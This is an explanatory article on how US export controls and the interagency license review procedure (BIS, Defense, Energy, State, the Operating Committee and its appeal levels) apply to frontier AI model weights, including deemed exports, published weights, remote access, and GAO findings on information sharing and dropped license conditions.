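# Interagency export review of frontier AI model weights

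## What are model weights, and when are they exported?

In an interagency export review, several government departments read the same application to send a sensitive item abroad, then advise or vote on whether to allow the export. The procedure was developed for physical goods and the technical knowledge behind them. In January 2025 the United States issued a rule extending it to model weights, the file of learned numbers at the core of an advanced AI system. The government never enforced the rule and rescinded it in November 2026. Five months earlier, in June, the Commerce Department had placed two of Anthropic's models under a licensing order.

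### Weights, code, data and services

An AI model is a program that performs a long series of mathematical operations on whatever a user enters. Its developers first choose the operations and their arrangement (the architecture) and write them in computer code. The program can already run at this stage, but its output is close to meaningless. During training, the developers feed it large quantities of data while an optimization algorithm evaluates its output and repeatedly adjusts the weights, the numbers that set how heavily each operation counts. This account follows the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), a since-rescinded rule usually called the AI Diffusion Rule. The Bureau (BIS) is the part of the Commerce Department that licenses exports of items with both civilian and military uses.

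The University of Washington's *Source Code and Object Code* describes source code as text that a programmer writes, and object code as the machine-readable file that a compiler makes from it. Weights are neither, because nobody writes them and a processor does not execute them as instructions. Instead, code loads the weights and calculates with them. Weights are also distinct from the text and images used to train the model, so a person who has the weights does not necessarily have the training data. With a chat service, the developer keeps the weights on servers it controls, runs the model there, and sends back only the answer. Other companies' software can use the same arrangement through an application programming interface (API), a channel by which one program sends requests to another.

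The weights are the hardest of these parts to replace. Architectures and supporting code are often public, and rivals can reverse-engineer much of the rest. BIS estimated in 2025 that training a new set of weights for a frontier model took thousands of advanced chips running for several months or more. Anyone who obtains a finished set can skip that training. With suitable computers, they can run the model without an account or the developer's knowledge, and can train it further for their own purposes. Developers usually build in safeguards so that a chatbot will refuse to help with, say, a nerve agent or a cyberattack, but BIS warned that these are easier to remove for someone who has the weights. A developer can't recall a copied file the way it can close a user's account, and since ordinary computers can copy and send weights, one leak may be enough to spread them worldwide.

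The developer of a closed-weight model keeps its weights private, while anyone may download the weights of an open-weight model. The public can therefore use open weights in all the ways described in the previous paragraph.

### Export licensing in outline

Weights came under US export law as a dual-use item, meaning a good, software or technical information with both civilian and military uses. *Export Controls* (2025), a report by GAO, the audit office of Congress, gives advanced semiconductors and radars as examples. BIS carries out the underlying statute, the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA), through the Export Administration Regulations (EAR).

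Each entry on the Commerce Control List describes an item in technical terms and has a code, its Export Control Classification Number (ECCN). An item that falls under the regulations but has no entry is labeled EAR99. An item can fall under the regulations without needing a license, the government's permission for a particular export. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Part 734*, which covers the scope of the EAR, the need for a license depends on what the item is, where it is going, who will receive it and what they will do with it. The same item may need a license for export to an adversary but not to an ally. Some exports that would otherwise need a license qualify for a standing exception.

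An exporter that needs a license applies to BIS. The Departments of Defense, Energy and State, known as the reviewing agencies, can each read the application and recommend that BIS approve it, deny it or return it without action. If the agencies disagree, the case goes up through a dispute procedure. According to GAO, BIS then records the final decision. A license may carry conditions, such as limits on who may use the item.

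### Sending, showing and publishing the file

A model can reach a foreign user in four ways, which export law has treated very differently. Its developer can send the file of weights abroad, let a foreign employee handle the file inside the United States, publish it for anyone to download, or keep it in the United States and answer queries over the internet.

Sending model weights abroad is the most straightforward kind of export. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) defines an export as an actual shipment or transmission out of the United States, in any manner, so uploading weights to a server in Frankfurt counts, as does carrying them there on a hard drive. Later transfers are also controlled. Moving the weights from Germany to another country is a reexport, and changing their user or use within Germany is an in-country transfer. All three can occur without a foreign buyer. In the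 AI Diffusion Rule, BIS noted that American developers may need to store their models at facilities abroad just to give foreign customers good service.

The definition has a large exception for encrypted files. Sending or storing unclassified technology or software abroad under end-to-end encryption is not an export if the encryption is strong enough, no third party has the means to decrypt the file, and the company does not deliberately store it in Country Group D:5, a list of countries under US arms embargo that includes China. Anyone who shares a password or decryption key, knowing that this will release the item without a required authorization, needs the same kind of authorization as for sending the item itself. An encrypted backup of model weights in Ireland therefore need not be an export, but a working copy there is harder to fit under the exception because a computer ordinarily has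 to decrypt weights to run them.

An export can also happen without the file leaving the building. Releasing technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States is a deemed export, which the Bureau of Industry and Security treats as an export to that person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. A release can be a conversation or an inspection of material that reveals the technology. For example, a San Francisco laboratory that shows controlled technology to a Chinese citizen on a work visa has exported it to China under this rule.

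The rule on deemed exports doesn't cover object code, so it matters whether weights count as technology or as object code. *Technology Definitions*, from the Defense Department's technology security office (DTSA), reproduces the EAR definition of technology, which covers information, in tangible or intangible form, that is necessary to develop, produce or use an item. Weights fit that definition fairly well, but they are useful only when run, which makes them look more like object code. In the AI Diffusion Rule, BIS described AI models as software programs but put their weights under a technology entry, ECCN 4E091. It softened the effect by waiving the deemed-export requirement for people who work for companies headquartered in the United States or in 18 listed partner destinations. BIS has since withdrawn the entry, and the control list now has no entry written for weights that would settle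 which category they belong to.

Once model weights are published, they are not subject to the EAR, no matter who downloads them, including a foreign military. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) considers unclassified technology or software published when the public can get it with no restriction on sharing it further, and posting it on an open website is enough. A developer that gives weights only to approved applicants who promise not to share them has not published them. The exemption is a policy choice, and BIS has made exceptions to it. Some published encryption software is still controlled, as are files posted online that a machine tool or 3D printer can use directly to make a gun.

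BIS made no such exception for open-weight models in 2025. It judged that the benefits to small firms and independent safety researchers outweighed the risks for the time being, and promised to keep watching. Reddie (2026) also gives a practical reason in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, which is that nobody can contain the distribution of a model after its release. The result is still strange, because a developer may need permission to send its weights to one foreign company but not to publish them for everyone.

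### Answering queries while the file stays put

Most people who use a frontier model never receive its weights; they send questions to a data center, which returns answers. The government has traditionally based its view of such arrangements on two advisory letters that BIS wrote long before chatbots were common.

In the earlier letter, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2009) told a company that providing computing power over the internet is not subject to the EAR, because the provider ships or transmits nothing to the customer. The provider therefore did not have to ask about customers' nationality. However, an American provider still needs a license if it knows its service will directly assist in making chemical or biological weapons, or missiles in certain countries.

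The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Advisory Opinion on Cloud-based Storefronts* (2014) dealt with a service closer to a chatbot. The program belonged to the online store and ran on an American server. A foreign user could send it data and get the processed data back. The bureau concluded that no export of software takes place, even though the user can use every feature of the program. Export Law Blog's *Some Clouds Do Have Silver Linings (or Not)* used Photoshop to show why this is puzzling, since a person abroad who runs it on an American server uses it exactly as if it were on their own hard drive.

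BIS did say in 2014 that there may be an export of technology in such a case, but it did not elaborate. The remark hardly matters for photo-editing software. A capable model, however, might explain to a user how to make a controlled item, and that answer could itself be controlled technology, whatever one concludes about the weights.

The AI Diffusion Rule made the same distinction. BIS required a license for the most advanced closed weights but placed no new restrictions on access through applications and APIs, so that foreign users could benefit from the models while the weights stayed in places BIS considered secure.

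The June 2026 order to Anthropic disturbed that arrangement. It concerned foreign nationals' access to the company's models, but Reddie points out that with a service of this kind, the weights stay in the United States and only access to the capability crosses the border. He adds that if giving a foreign national access were a deemed export, the export could happen with both the model and the user in the United States. In *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*, Hoefer (2026) asks whether the export would be the weights, the act of running the model, or the capability. He argues that the regulations cover the release of a file but are an awkward fit for a model that replies in real time.

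In November BIS issued a rule on the remote use of advanced chips, the same rule that rescinded the AI Diffusion Rule. It requires a license for chips and servers bound for a data center that supplies more than a set amount of computing power to companies headquartered in China, Macau or another D:5 country. Even chips already installed abroad can need a new authorization if the data center starts serving such companies, according to the National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). The law firm WilmerHale, in *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), treats this as a significant exception to the 2009 advice. It doubts whether BIS has the statutory authority for all of the rule, since a bill to extend ECRA to remote access has not become law. The license requirement applies to the hardware, and the rule does not restore a license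 requirement for weights or add one for a model's answers.

### What reaches the reviewers

The reviewing agencies see only what exporters file, so they have nothing to review when the law requires no license. GAO notes that they may look at any license application submitted to Commerce, but they do not decide who has to apply. Exporters first decide that for themselves and can ask for an opinion if they are unsure. Other departments help develop new controls, but under the EAR only the Bureau of Industry and Security is responsible for determining whether an item is subject to the regulations and which license requirements apply to it.

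As of December 2026, most ways of sharing a model therefore produce no paperwork for Defense, Energy or State. A developer that publishes its weights files nothing, and one that answers queries from abroad has traditionally filed nothing either. A developer that sends its weights to a customer in Germany ordinarily doesn't need to apply for a license, because weights no longer have their own list entry. It does need to apply if BIS has told it by letter that it needs a license, or if the recipient or use triggers a requirement, for example because the recipient is on the Entity List. That list is the government's register of parties it considers a risk to national security or foreign policy.

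## How do agencies review an export license application together?

When an application does reach BIS, it enters a procedure that dates from the 1990s. The statute governing dual-use exports had expired in August 1994, and the government was keeping its controls in force under emergency powers. *Executive Order 12981* (Clinton, 1995), a written instruction from the president to the departments, set out which departments could review an application, how long they had, and who would decide if they disagreed. Commerce kept the power to issue licenses, but State, Defense, Energy and the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency could review any application Commerce received. The government has since abolished the arms control agency, and the amended order in the U.S. Code names only the other three.

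Congress left this procedure in place when it passed ECRA in 2018. The statute, as codified, requires Commerce to make licensing decisions with the participation of "appropriate" federal agencies. Congress added a nonbinding statement that licensing should be consistent with the 1995 order. The review committees are therefore based mainly on an order that a president can amend alone. Clinton amended it twice in 1996 for particular technologies. The detailed rules are in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Application Processing, Issuance, and Denial*, a part of the EAR.

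### The first 39 days

Suppose a developer wants to send the weights of a closed model to a cloud company's data center in Brazil, and BIS has told the developer by letter that this export needs a license. The review deadlines run in calendar days, starting when BIS registers the application by entering it in its electronic licensing system.

BIS has 9 days to do an initial review. Its staff check how the exporter has classified the item, ask for missing documents, and consider how reliable each party is, using any intelligence they have. They can return the application if it needs no license, approve it, tell the exporter that they intend to deny it, or refer it to the other departments. The regulations encourage BIS to decide without a referral where possible, though it can't override the other departments' right to review. A department that has no interest in reviewing a certain type of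 application can give BIS a delegation of authority, which lets BIS process those applications without referring them to that department.

A referral goes to all the reviewing agencies at once, and they look for different things. Mi-Yong Kim, who chaired the Operating Committee from 2015 to June 2021, described their outlooks in Bass, Berry & Sims' *Behind The Curtain At Commerce's Operating Committee* (October 2021). Defense asks mainly whether the export would strengthen the recipient country's military. Energy concentrates on nuclear weapons, and State on relations with the country concerned. Commerce contributes knowledge of the market, such as whether the buyer could easily get a substitute elsewhere. If so, a denial would make the American exporter lose a sale without keeping much from the buyer. For model weights, the availability of a substitute would probably depend on how close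 the best freely downloadable models came to the one in the application.

Within 10 days of the referral, each agency must tell BIS if it needs information that the file lacks. Within 30 days, it must recommend approval, approval with conditions, or denial. An agency that recommends denial must give its reasons and cite both the statute and the regulation that support them. If an agency sends no recommendation in time, or objects without those reasons and citations, it is treated as having no objection to BIS's decision.

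Under the citation rule, an agency can't base an objection on a general worry about a technology. A Defense Department official might believe that a model is too capable to leave the country, but the control list no longer has an entry for model weights that the official could cite. The official would have to base the objection on something else in the regulations, such as the recipient, the intended use, or BIS's reason for requiring a license.

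### When the agencies disagree

Suppose State and Energy would approve the Brazilian transfer with conditions, but Defense recommends denial because it doubts the data center can protect the file from theft. The application then goes to the Operating Committee and can go up three more levels after that. The table shows the longest each step can take if nothing pauses the time limit.

| Step | Days allowed | Latest day |
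|---|---|---|
| BIS checks the application and refers it | 9 | 9 |
| Defense, Energy and State make recommendations | 30 | 39 |
| The chair of the Operating Committee decides | 14 | 53 |
| A dissenting agency appeals to the Advisory Committee on Export Policy (ACEP) | 5 | 58 |
| ACEP votes | 11 | 69 |
| A dissenting agency appeals to the Export Administration Review Board | 5 | 74 |
| The Board votes | 11 | 85 |
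| A dissenting agency appeals to the President | 5 | 90 |

Commerce, Defense, Energy and State send representatives to the Operating Committee. The representatives make recommendations but don't normally vote, and the chair decides alone. The Secretary of Commerce appoints the chair, a career civil servant at Commerce. According to Kim, the chair is supposed to act as a neutral judge rather than as Commerce's advocate. A separate official represents Commerce in the discussion. The applicant can also present information in person, in an open session of the committee.

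If the chair approves the license with conditions, Defense has 5 days to appeal to ACEP in writing. The appeal must again cite a statute and a regulation, and it must come from a Senate-confirmed presidential appointee or someone properly acting in such a post, not from Defense's committee representative alone. If nobody appeals in time, the chair's decision is final.

ACEP's members are officials at about the level of assistant secretary, and Commerce's assistant secretary for export administration chairs it. They decide by majority vote. According to Kim, the decision of the Operating Committee's chair stands if the vote is tied, though this rule is not in the order or the regulations. Four departments vote, so Defense needs three votes to overturn the approval. If Commerce sides with the chair, Defense has to persuade both State and Energy, which in this example have already recommended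 approval.

The next appeal goes to the Export Administration Review Board, whose voting members are the Secretaries of Commerce, Defense, Energy and State. The head of the dissenting department must request the appeal in writing. The Secretary of Commerce chairs the Board and can call a meeting without an appeal. The Board decides by majority vote, and a department head who loses the vote has 5 days to appeal in writing to the President.

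Few cases get that far. The National Research Council's *Export Control Challenges Associated with Securing the Homeland* (2012) noted that the Board had not met in more than 20 years, and Kim wrote in 2021 that such cases were rare. In practice, ACEP usually has the last word. Officials may still bargain differently at lower levels because a case can go to the President, but there is no public record of their discussions to show whether they do.

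Some agencies can take part without voting. The order gives nonvoting places to the military's Joint Chiefs of Staff and the Central Intelligence Agency, and the committees may invite others. Kim mentions NASA and the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the Commerce agency that works on measurement and technical standards. The Department of Homeland Security did not exist in 1995, and the National Research Council found in 2012 that the department took part in the Operating Committee and ACEP only informally. The Council recommended giving it a vote on exports connected with counterterrorism. An agency with useful knowledge of AI could advise the committees on the Brazilian application, but it could not vote unless the order were changed.

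### What stops the clock

The 90-day limit excludes quite a lot of time. The clock stops when a reviewing agency asks for missing information and restarts when the information arrives. It also stops when the applicant agrees to a delay, for example to answer BIS's questions or consider proposed conditions. If Defense asked the developer for a security audit of the Brazilian data center and the audit took two months, those months would not count.

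Inquiries abroad can also stop the review clock. In a pre-license check, American officials establish who the recipient is and whether the application describes the recipient truthfully. This time is excluded only if the check goes through government channels and officials meet two 5-day limits, one for requesting the check and one for finishing the analysis. The clock can also stop while the State Department obtains a promise, which it may need, from the foreign government about how the recipient will use the item. Time is also excluded for consultation with foreign governments under an international arrangement and, for sensitive exports to governments that the United States lists as sponsors of terrorism, for a 30-day notice to Congress.

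BIS must resolve the application or refer it to the President within 90 days. The order sets no deadline for the President, so the applicant may still have no answer after 90 days.

Members of Congress have called for both faster and slower reviews. In ECRA, Congress said that Commerce should generally decide within 30 days of an application, which is less than the 39 days that BIS and the reviewing agencies can use before any dispute begins. Five years later, a December 2023 report by Michael McCaul, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, argued that the Operating Committee's short deadlines kept the security agencies from contributing properly to disputes, according to the law firm Baker McKenzie's summary, *House Committee Chairman Issues Report on Problems and Recommendations for BIS*. They could both be right, because an ordinary machine part may not need 30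 days of review, while 14 days is a short time to settle a dispute about what a new model can do.

If BIS intends to deny a license, it must tell the applicant within 5 days of the decision. It must also give the legal basis, the considerations behind the decision as far as national security allows, and any changes that would make it reconsider. The applicant then has 20 days to respond. Unless BIS announces that it has changed its decision, the denial becomes final on the 45th day after the notice, and the applicant has another 45 days to appeal. Kim acknowledges that companies find the process frustrating, because they learn the decision but not which department objected or what its officials said. That makes it hard for a company to predict the outcome of its next application, even one for the same customer.

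### Technologies the committee can vote on

For a few technologies, the Operating Committee can decide by majority vote instead of leaving the decision to its chair. *Executive Order 13020* (1996) created this exception for commercial communication satellites and for technology used in the hottest parts of aircraft engines. Both were moving from the State Department's list of military items to Commerce's control list. The exception let the other departments outvote Commerce without an appeal.

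Congress extended the exception in ECRA, and it now covers jet engine hot-section technology, commercial communication satellites, and "emerging or foundational technology". The last category comes from another part of ECRA, which requires an interagency effort to identify new technologies that are essential to national security and to control their export. AI is an obvious candidate for this category, and BIS told GAO that cooperation between departments was essential for evaluating technologies such as AI and quantum computing.

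If the government treated frontier model weights as an emerging technology, Defense, Energy and State could together overrule Commerce in the Brazilian case at the Operating Committee by day 53, without a Senate-confirmed official having to sign an appeal. Defense still could not do this alone, since it would have only one of the four votes.

However, classifying model weights as an emerging technology would permit a vote without guaranteeing one. Kim describes emerging technologies as cases the committee decides by vote, but under the statute such matters only "may be decided by majority vote". The current regulations on the Operating Committee mention only a decision by the chair. Rich McCormick, a Republican congressman from Georgia, told the House in 2024 that the chair typically ruled without calling a vote, according to the Congressional Record's *Review of Interagency Dispute Resolution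 Process* (2024).

### Specialist groups, and none for AI

An agency doesn't have to form its recommendation by itself. The regulations list four standing groups in which officials from different departments can pool their expertise before the 30 days are up, all with the State Department in the chair:

- The Missile Technology Export Control Group considers missile technology.
- The SubGroup on Nuclear Export Coordination considers items that could contribute to nuclear weapons.
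- The Shield considers chemical and biological weapons.
- The Remote Sensing Interagency Working Group considers certain satellites that observe the Earth, along with their sensitive components and technology.

The list, current to March 2026, includes no group for AI. The three weapons groups might still see an application for model weights, because they also review items outside their own control lists. The Shield, for example, considers applications for other items if the destination, user or intended use raises a concern about chemical or biological weapons. A plan to send weights to a laboratory with suspected links to a weapons program would qualify. The Brazilian cloud company's application would not qualify unless officials had a similar suspicion about its customers. Otherwise, the departments would review it without a standing group, even if their main worry was that the model could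 help somebody design a pathogen.

The Emerging Technology Steering Committee, which GAO describes, deals with a subject closer to AI. Its core members (Commerce, Defense, Energy and State) use it to work out which new technologies the government should control and where to set the technical thresholds, not to review individual applications.

The government has adapted the system to a single technology before. The remote sensing group handles a short list of items that the regulations identify by classification number. The government could define an AI group's work in the same way, though it would first have to give model weights a classification number again.

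Encryption is a closer parallel, since it involved software and required new expertise. When the government moved commercial encryption products to Commerce's control list, *Executive Order 13026* (Clinton, 1996) made the Justice Department a full member of the Operating Committee for encryption cases, with a vote at ACEP and on the Board. The order also barred officials from treating encryption software as "technology", on the grounds that the government controlled it for what it could do and not for any information it might convey. The same reasoning could apply to model weights, but BIS put them under a technology entry in 2025. The encryption order shows that a president can change both committee membership and an item's legal treatment in a single document, if the White House thinks the existing departments are missing something.

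### How often cases go up

Most applications never become disputes. Kim wrote that traditionally about 1 percent of applications went to the Operating Committee, and that agencies appealed 5 to 10 percent of its decisions to ACEP. According to GAO, BIS processed 24,782 applications in 2013. At Kim's rates, that many applications would produce about 250 cases for the Operating Committee and 12 to 25 for ACEP.

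These figures cover the period up to 2021 and measure disagreement imperfectly. Officials from the reviewing agencies told GAO that they had sometimes recommended denial only to start the dispute procedure, which gave them information about an application that they had trouble getting otherwise. An agency may also have doubts about an export but let it pass because it can't find a regulation to cite or doesn't think the case is worth an appeal.

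The kinds of cases that get escalated are more informative about AI than the average escalation rate. Kim writes that cases are escalated because of new issues, concerns about a party to the deal, different readings of the regulations, or inconsistent earlier decisions. A first application to export a frontier model's weights would raise at least a new issue, and probably a disagreement about the regulations.

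Something similar happened when the government tightened its rules on Chinese technology companies. Exporters began to need licenses to send lower-level technology to Huawei, the telecommunications company, in 2019 and to the chipmaker SMIC in 2020, but the new rules did not make clear which applications the agencies should approve. In August 2020 the government also extended its controls to many foreign-made products bound for Huawei if their makers had used American technology or software. Kim says the Operating Committee and ACEP then faced a massive number of these cases. Some of their decisions set precedents, but they treated others as one-offs, and by late 2021 she found it very difficult to predict how a new case would turn out. A license requirement for model weights could lead to similarly unpredictable decisions if it lacked clear criteria for approval.

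### The argument over the chair's power

The Huawei cases also strengthened an old complaint that Commerce has too much influence over disputes because one of its employees decides them. In 2021, House Republicans proposed changing the procedure through amendments to the annual defense bill and to the EAGLE Act, a bill on competition with China. According to Kim, the change would have let any one agency's view dominate decisions about national security and foreign policy. She thought its supporters believed that Commerce routinely ignored the Defense Department's objections and issued licenses anyway.

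McCaul, who offered the Republican version of the EAGLE Act, called the transfer of American technology to Chinese companies and their military one of the biggest threats the country faced, in a speech published in the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *McCaul Offers Amendments to the EAGLE Act*. Anyone who shares that view has a sensible argument for giving Defense more say. Defense knows most about military uses, and a mistaken approval may be impossible to reverse, whereas the usual result of a mistaken denial is a lost sale. The argument is stronger for model weights because the recipient can copy them.

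Kim replied that the premise was false. In recent years, she wrote, the vast majority of the chair's decisions had followed unanimous recommendations from the agencies. Since cases come to the committee only when the agencies disagree, they presumably reached agreement on most cases after discussing them. When the chair departed from Defense's advice, according to Kim, either the facts did not support the recommendation or it did not meet the regulatory requirements for a denial.

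She also defended the design, saying that the committee's members are civil servants who apply existing rules to the facts, and that the system gives each department's expertise equal consideration so that none can dominate. She argued that a department that dislikes the results should try to change the regulations instead of asking the chair to depart from them in a particular case. The 2021 amendment did not pass.

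Critics then proposed a milder change, which was to let the Operating Committee decide more cases by majority vote. McCaul recommended this in his 2023 report, and McCormick put it in a bill, H.R. 6602, which the House passed in March 2024. The bill would have changed "may be decided" to "shall be decided" for the technologies already in the statute, and added all cases involving Russia or countries under a US arms embargo, including China. The chair would still have decided when the committee could not reach a majority. Susan Wild, a Democrat who spoke in favor, hoped this provision would reduce the number of appeals.

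McCormick supported the bill with statistics, some of which he misread. He told the House that the chair had ignored everybody else's objections 60 percent of the time. *House 90-Day Review Report Calls for Win at All Costs Approach* correctly reports the underlying figure as a 60 percent increase in decisions without consensus over fiscal years 2017 to 2019. An increase from 10 such decisions to 16 would also be 60 percent, so the figure doesn't show how common they were. He also said that BIS had denied less than 2 percent of licenses over six months in 2020 and 2021, while approving $100 billion worth for Huawei and SMIC. Those approvals may have been unwise, but a low denial rate doesn't show that other departments opposed them.

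McCormick also said in the same speech that more than 10 percent of the time, the chair appeared to have taken a position that only one other member of the committee supported. If he meant one of the four departments, the chair was siding with one department against the other three, and a majority vote would have reversed those decisions immediately.

The three departments could already have reversed those decisions, though, by appealing to ACEP, where they would have had the votes. Majority voting would mainly save them from having to find a senior official to sign an appeal within 5 days. That could matter a good deal to busy departments, but it wouldn't help Defense when no other department sides with it, which was the grievance Kim described in 2021.

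Neither side has proved its case about the chair's past conduct. Kim is defending her own decisions, and outsiders can't check them because the discussions are confidential. Her account of the chair as a neutral judge is persuasive for cases with clear rules. It is weaker for cases like Huawei's, where she concedes that the rules left many gray areas, and it would be weaker still for frontier model weights, where the chair would have few rules or precedents to apply. Whoever decides such cases is partly making policy, and that is a better reason for a vote than McCormick's statistics.

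Congress was still working on the procedure in 2026. In April, the House Foreign Affairs Committee (2026) voted 44–0 to send the full House another McCormick bill on the dispute process, H.R. 7962. Other bills concern what happens before the agencies have an application to review. *Action Alert* (2026), from the advocacy group FDD Action, describes two of them. One, by McCaul, would put "is-informed" letters, like the one in the Brazilian example, through interagency review. The other would let Defense, Energy and State propose new export controls directly. In June, McCaul's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* proposed adding provisions on licenses under is-informed letters to the annual defense bill.

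## What can each agency see of a shared application?

Defense, Energy and State do not use the same computer system as BIS. They can read what the exporter filed, but they have more difficulty getting the information BIS has found about the foreign buyer, and sometimes they do not know that it exists.

### From the exporter to the reviewers

In the Brazilian case, the developer would apply through SNAP-R, the website where exporters file applications and track their progress. BIS requires electronic filing, with a few exceptions, such as for applicants without internet access. Licensing officers at BIS then process the application in the Commerce USXPORTS Exporter Support System (CUESS), which is unclassified. When they refer it to the other departments, the application passes into USXPORTS, the Defense Department's separate, classified system. Officials at Defense, Energy and State read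 it there and enter their recommendations.

BIS keeps its own reports and other supporting documents on a classified SharePoint site, a website for storing and searching files. If the agencies disagree about an application, BIS also sends them information by classified email before they meet. In June 2025 GAO set out who could use each of these systems:

| System | What it is for | Can Defense, Energy and State use it? |
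|---|---|---|
| CUESS (unclassified) | BIS processes applications | Intermittently, for example during the pandemic and long USXPORTS outages |
| USXPORTS (classified) | BIS refers applications and the other agencies reply | Yes |
| SharePoint site (classified) | BIS stores reports and documents created since 2016 | On request, if BIS approves |
| Classified email | BIS sends information before interagency meetings | Yes |

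### The report a reviewer may never find

The most important documents on the SharePoint site are probably the Bona Fides Information Reports. BIS writes these to assess the risk that a foreign party will use an item in a worrying way or pass it on to someone who will. A report on the Brazilian cloud company might cover its owners and its other customers. Those facts would matter a great deal in a review of model weights, because an objection would probably have to be based on the recipient or the intended use.

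BIS does not upload these reports to USXPORTS. An Energy Department official who opens the Brazilian application there would see the developer's documents but no report, even if BIS had written one. Energy officials told GAO that they don't always know when a report exists or has been requested, so they may not know to look for it. Even an official who suspects there is a report may be unable to open it, because only a limited number of staff at Defense and Energy have access to the site. Getting access for more people takes time, and the 30 days for making a recommendation continue to run while they wait.

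The 1995 order, *Administration of Export Controls* (Federal Register, 1995), requires Commerce to refer an application together with "pertinent information" and requires departments to promptly answer each other's requests about past applications. A reviewer can also ask for missing facts, but the order has Commerce get them from the applicant. This works well for a missing contract but badly for a report already in BIS's files. In ECRA, Congress went further and required the export control system to allow "seamless access to and sharing of export control information" among the relevant agencies.

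Some reviewers have recommended denial just to start a dispute because of gaps like these. Officials admitted to GAO that this can waste staff time and lengthen the review. It also means a reviewer must cite legal grounds for denial before seeing the evidence that would support them.

Offices within a reviewing department may also fail to share information with each other. In a separate report on firearms exports, GAO recommended that the State Department office responsible for military exports share relevant parts of its internal watch list with the State bureau that works on Commerce's licenses. GAO also wanted State to consult its regional and specialist bureaus when deciding whether to review Commerce's applications. State agreed to do this but had reported no progress by April 2026.

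### Seven licenses with missing conditions

The reviewing agencies may also not see the final license. Suppose Defense drops its objection to the Brazilian transfer because the Operating Committee agrees on a condition about how the data center must protect the weights. Defense would expect the license BIS issues to include that condition.

Defense officials gave GAO seven examples of licenses from which, they said, BIS had removed one or more conditions after the committee had agreed on them. The end users were in China, India, Singapore, Ukraine and elsewhere. BIS had an explanation for each group of cases:

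- For three licenses, it had removed conditions that repeated assurances from the exporter.
- For two, it had removed conditions about items or uses that the exporter had not asked for or that did not apply to the transaction.
- For the remaining two, it said that it had ultimately imposed conditions. GAO does not say whether these were the ones the committee had agreed on.

BIS based the five removals on a memorandum it sent to the other agencies in November 2014. License conditions that merely restated the regulations had confused some exporters, so BIS introduced a standard opening statement for every license and told reviewers they no longer needed to add such conditions. According to Defense officials, the leaders of both agencies agree that the memorandum does not let BIS remove a condition without consulting the agency that recommended it. The officials also called the memorandum outdated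 and confusing, and were not sure the reviewing agencies had ever accepted it.

BIS may well have been right about the individual conditions. A condition on an item that nobody is exporting does no good, and one that repeats an assurance may add little. But BIS made these judgments alone, after the committee had finished. A department that has obtained the condition it wanted has no reason to appeal. If BIS then drops the condition after the appeal deadline, the department has given up its objection for nothing.

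Seven licenses is a tiny number next to the 37,943 applications that BIS processed in 2023, but there could be others, because nobody had searched for such cases systematically. Defense officials came across these seven when they looked up earlier licenses as precedents while reviewing new applications.

BIS told GAO that it had agreed in 2023 to stop removing conditions that conflicted with the memorandum and to send those cases to dispute resolution instead. GAO doubted that this would be enough, because in all seven of Defense's examples BIS had removed the conditions after dispute resolution.

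### The single system that never arrived

The government has long known that separate licensing systems cause problems. The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General (2002) examined whether Commerce had considered a single federal system for licensing dual-use exports. In 2009, the Obama administration made a single system one of the aims of its export control reforms. Officials had found that agencies could not see into each other's systems and so did not know who had approved or denied a license for the same goods.

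They chose USXPORTS as the basis for the new system. In October 2010 BIS signed an agreement with DTSA, the Defense Department office that runs USXPORTS, to move all BIS license processing to USXPORTS by February 2012 for about $1.3 million. By 2016 BIS had spent nearly $2.6 million and was still processing licenses in its own system.

The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Full Transition to the Nation's Single Export Licensing System Is Uncertain* (2016) mostly blames poor cooperation. BIS had stored 15 years of records inconsistently in an outdated database, which caused a technical problem at the start, but the two agencies solved it in six months for an extra $291,000. After that, different groups of BIS staff asked for different changes whenever DTSA demonstrated its work, and nobody had the job of choosing between them. BIS's full-time project manager left after nine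 months, and BIS did not replace them. When work stopped in December 2012, BIS had accepted only 23 percent of the functions that DTSA had built for it.

The agencies tried again in February 2014, with a new launch date in June. They spent part of the spring arguing about data formats, and testing began 44 days late. BIS then reported 121 problems. DTSA accepted that 22 percent needed correction. It attributed 27 percent to testers who did not know the system well enough, called 26 percent new requirements, and said that the system was working as designed in 16 percent. The inspector general's staff tested 12 of the 121 and found that 10 had been fixed. They had picked the 12 by judgment rather than at random, so the result does not show how many problems remained. Neither agency knew how many remained, and they met only twice in the seven months after testing ended.

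By then BIS needed USXPORTS less. Its old licensing system had serious security weaknesses and had to be shut down, so in 2013 BIS had started building a backup inside CUESS. It moved its licensing there in October 2014. A year later the agencies added a link that let other departments review BIS's applications through USXPORTS. GAO found roughly the same arrangement in 2025.

Even the link was incomplete in 2016, because the Defense Department had not approved the software required to protect a classified system when it automatically receives data from an unclassified one. Staff instead transferred the applications by hand three times a day. That delay is small in a 30-day review. The lack of a common file is a bigger problem, because each department depends on what another one decides to send.

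BIS and Defense still disagreed about the remedy in 2025. Defense officials told GAO that USXPORTS was supposed to be the official licensing database for every agency, but that BIS used it only for referrals. BIS replied that adding ways to share information in USXPORTS was Defense's responsibility. It suggested either changing CUESS so that documents BIS uploads there would pass into USXPORTS, or building a new portal for classified information that all reviewers could use. BIS asked for $3.5 million in its 2025 budget to start modernizing its computer systems more broadly, but Congress kept BIS's funding for that year at the 2024 level.

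### What has changed since the audit

GAO recommended that Commerce work with the other departments to give them access to all relevant information on each application. It also recommended that BIS consult them before changing their conditions, and that the four departments agree on new written guidance about conditions. Commerce accepted all of these recommendations and another on staffing.

In December 2025, however, Commerce told GAO that it did not plan to respond further, and GAO still listed every recommendation as open in October 2026. BIS could have made improvements without reporting them, but there is no public sign that it has. The one visible change, a new site for exporters' filings, does not give Energy officials access to Bona Fides reports. BIS moved SNAP-R to that site on June 30, 2025, four days after GAO published its audit, according to Crowell & Moring's *SNAP-R Legacy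 Site to Be Decommissioned June 30* (2025).

### What the law keeps confidential

Companies put sensitive information in license applications, and the law protects it mainly from the public. ECRA's *Enforcement* section in the U.S. Code requires the government to withhold the application, the license and any related information unless the Secretary of Commerce determines that release is in the national interest. The public can't obtain this information through a freedom-of-information request. The same protection covers requests for BIS's opinion on how to classify an item.

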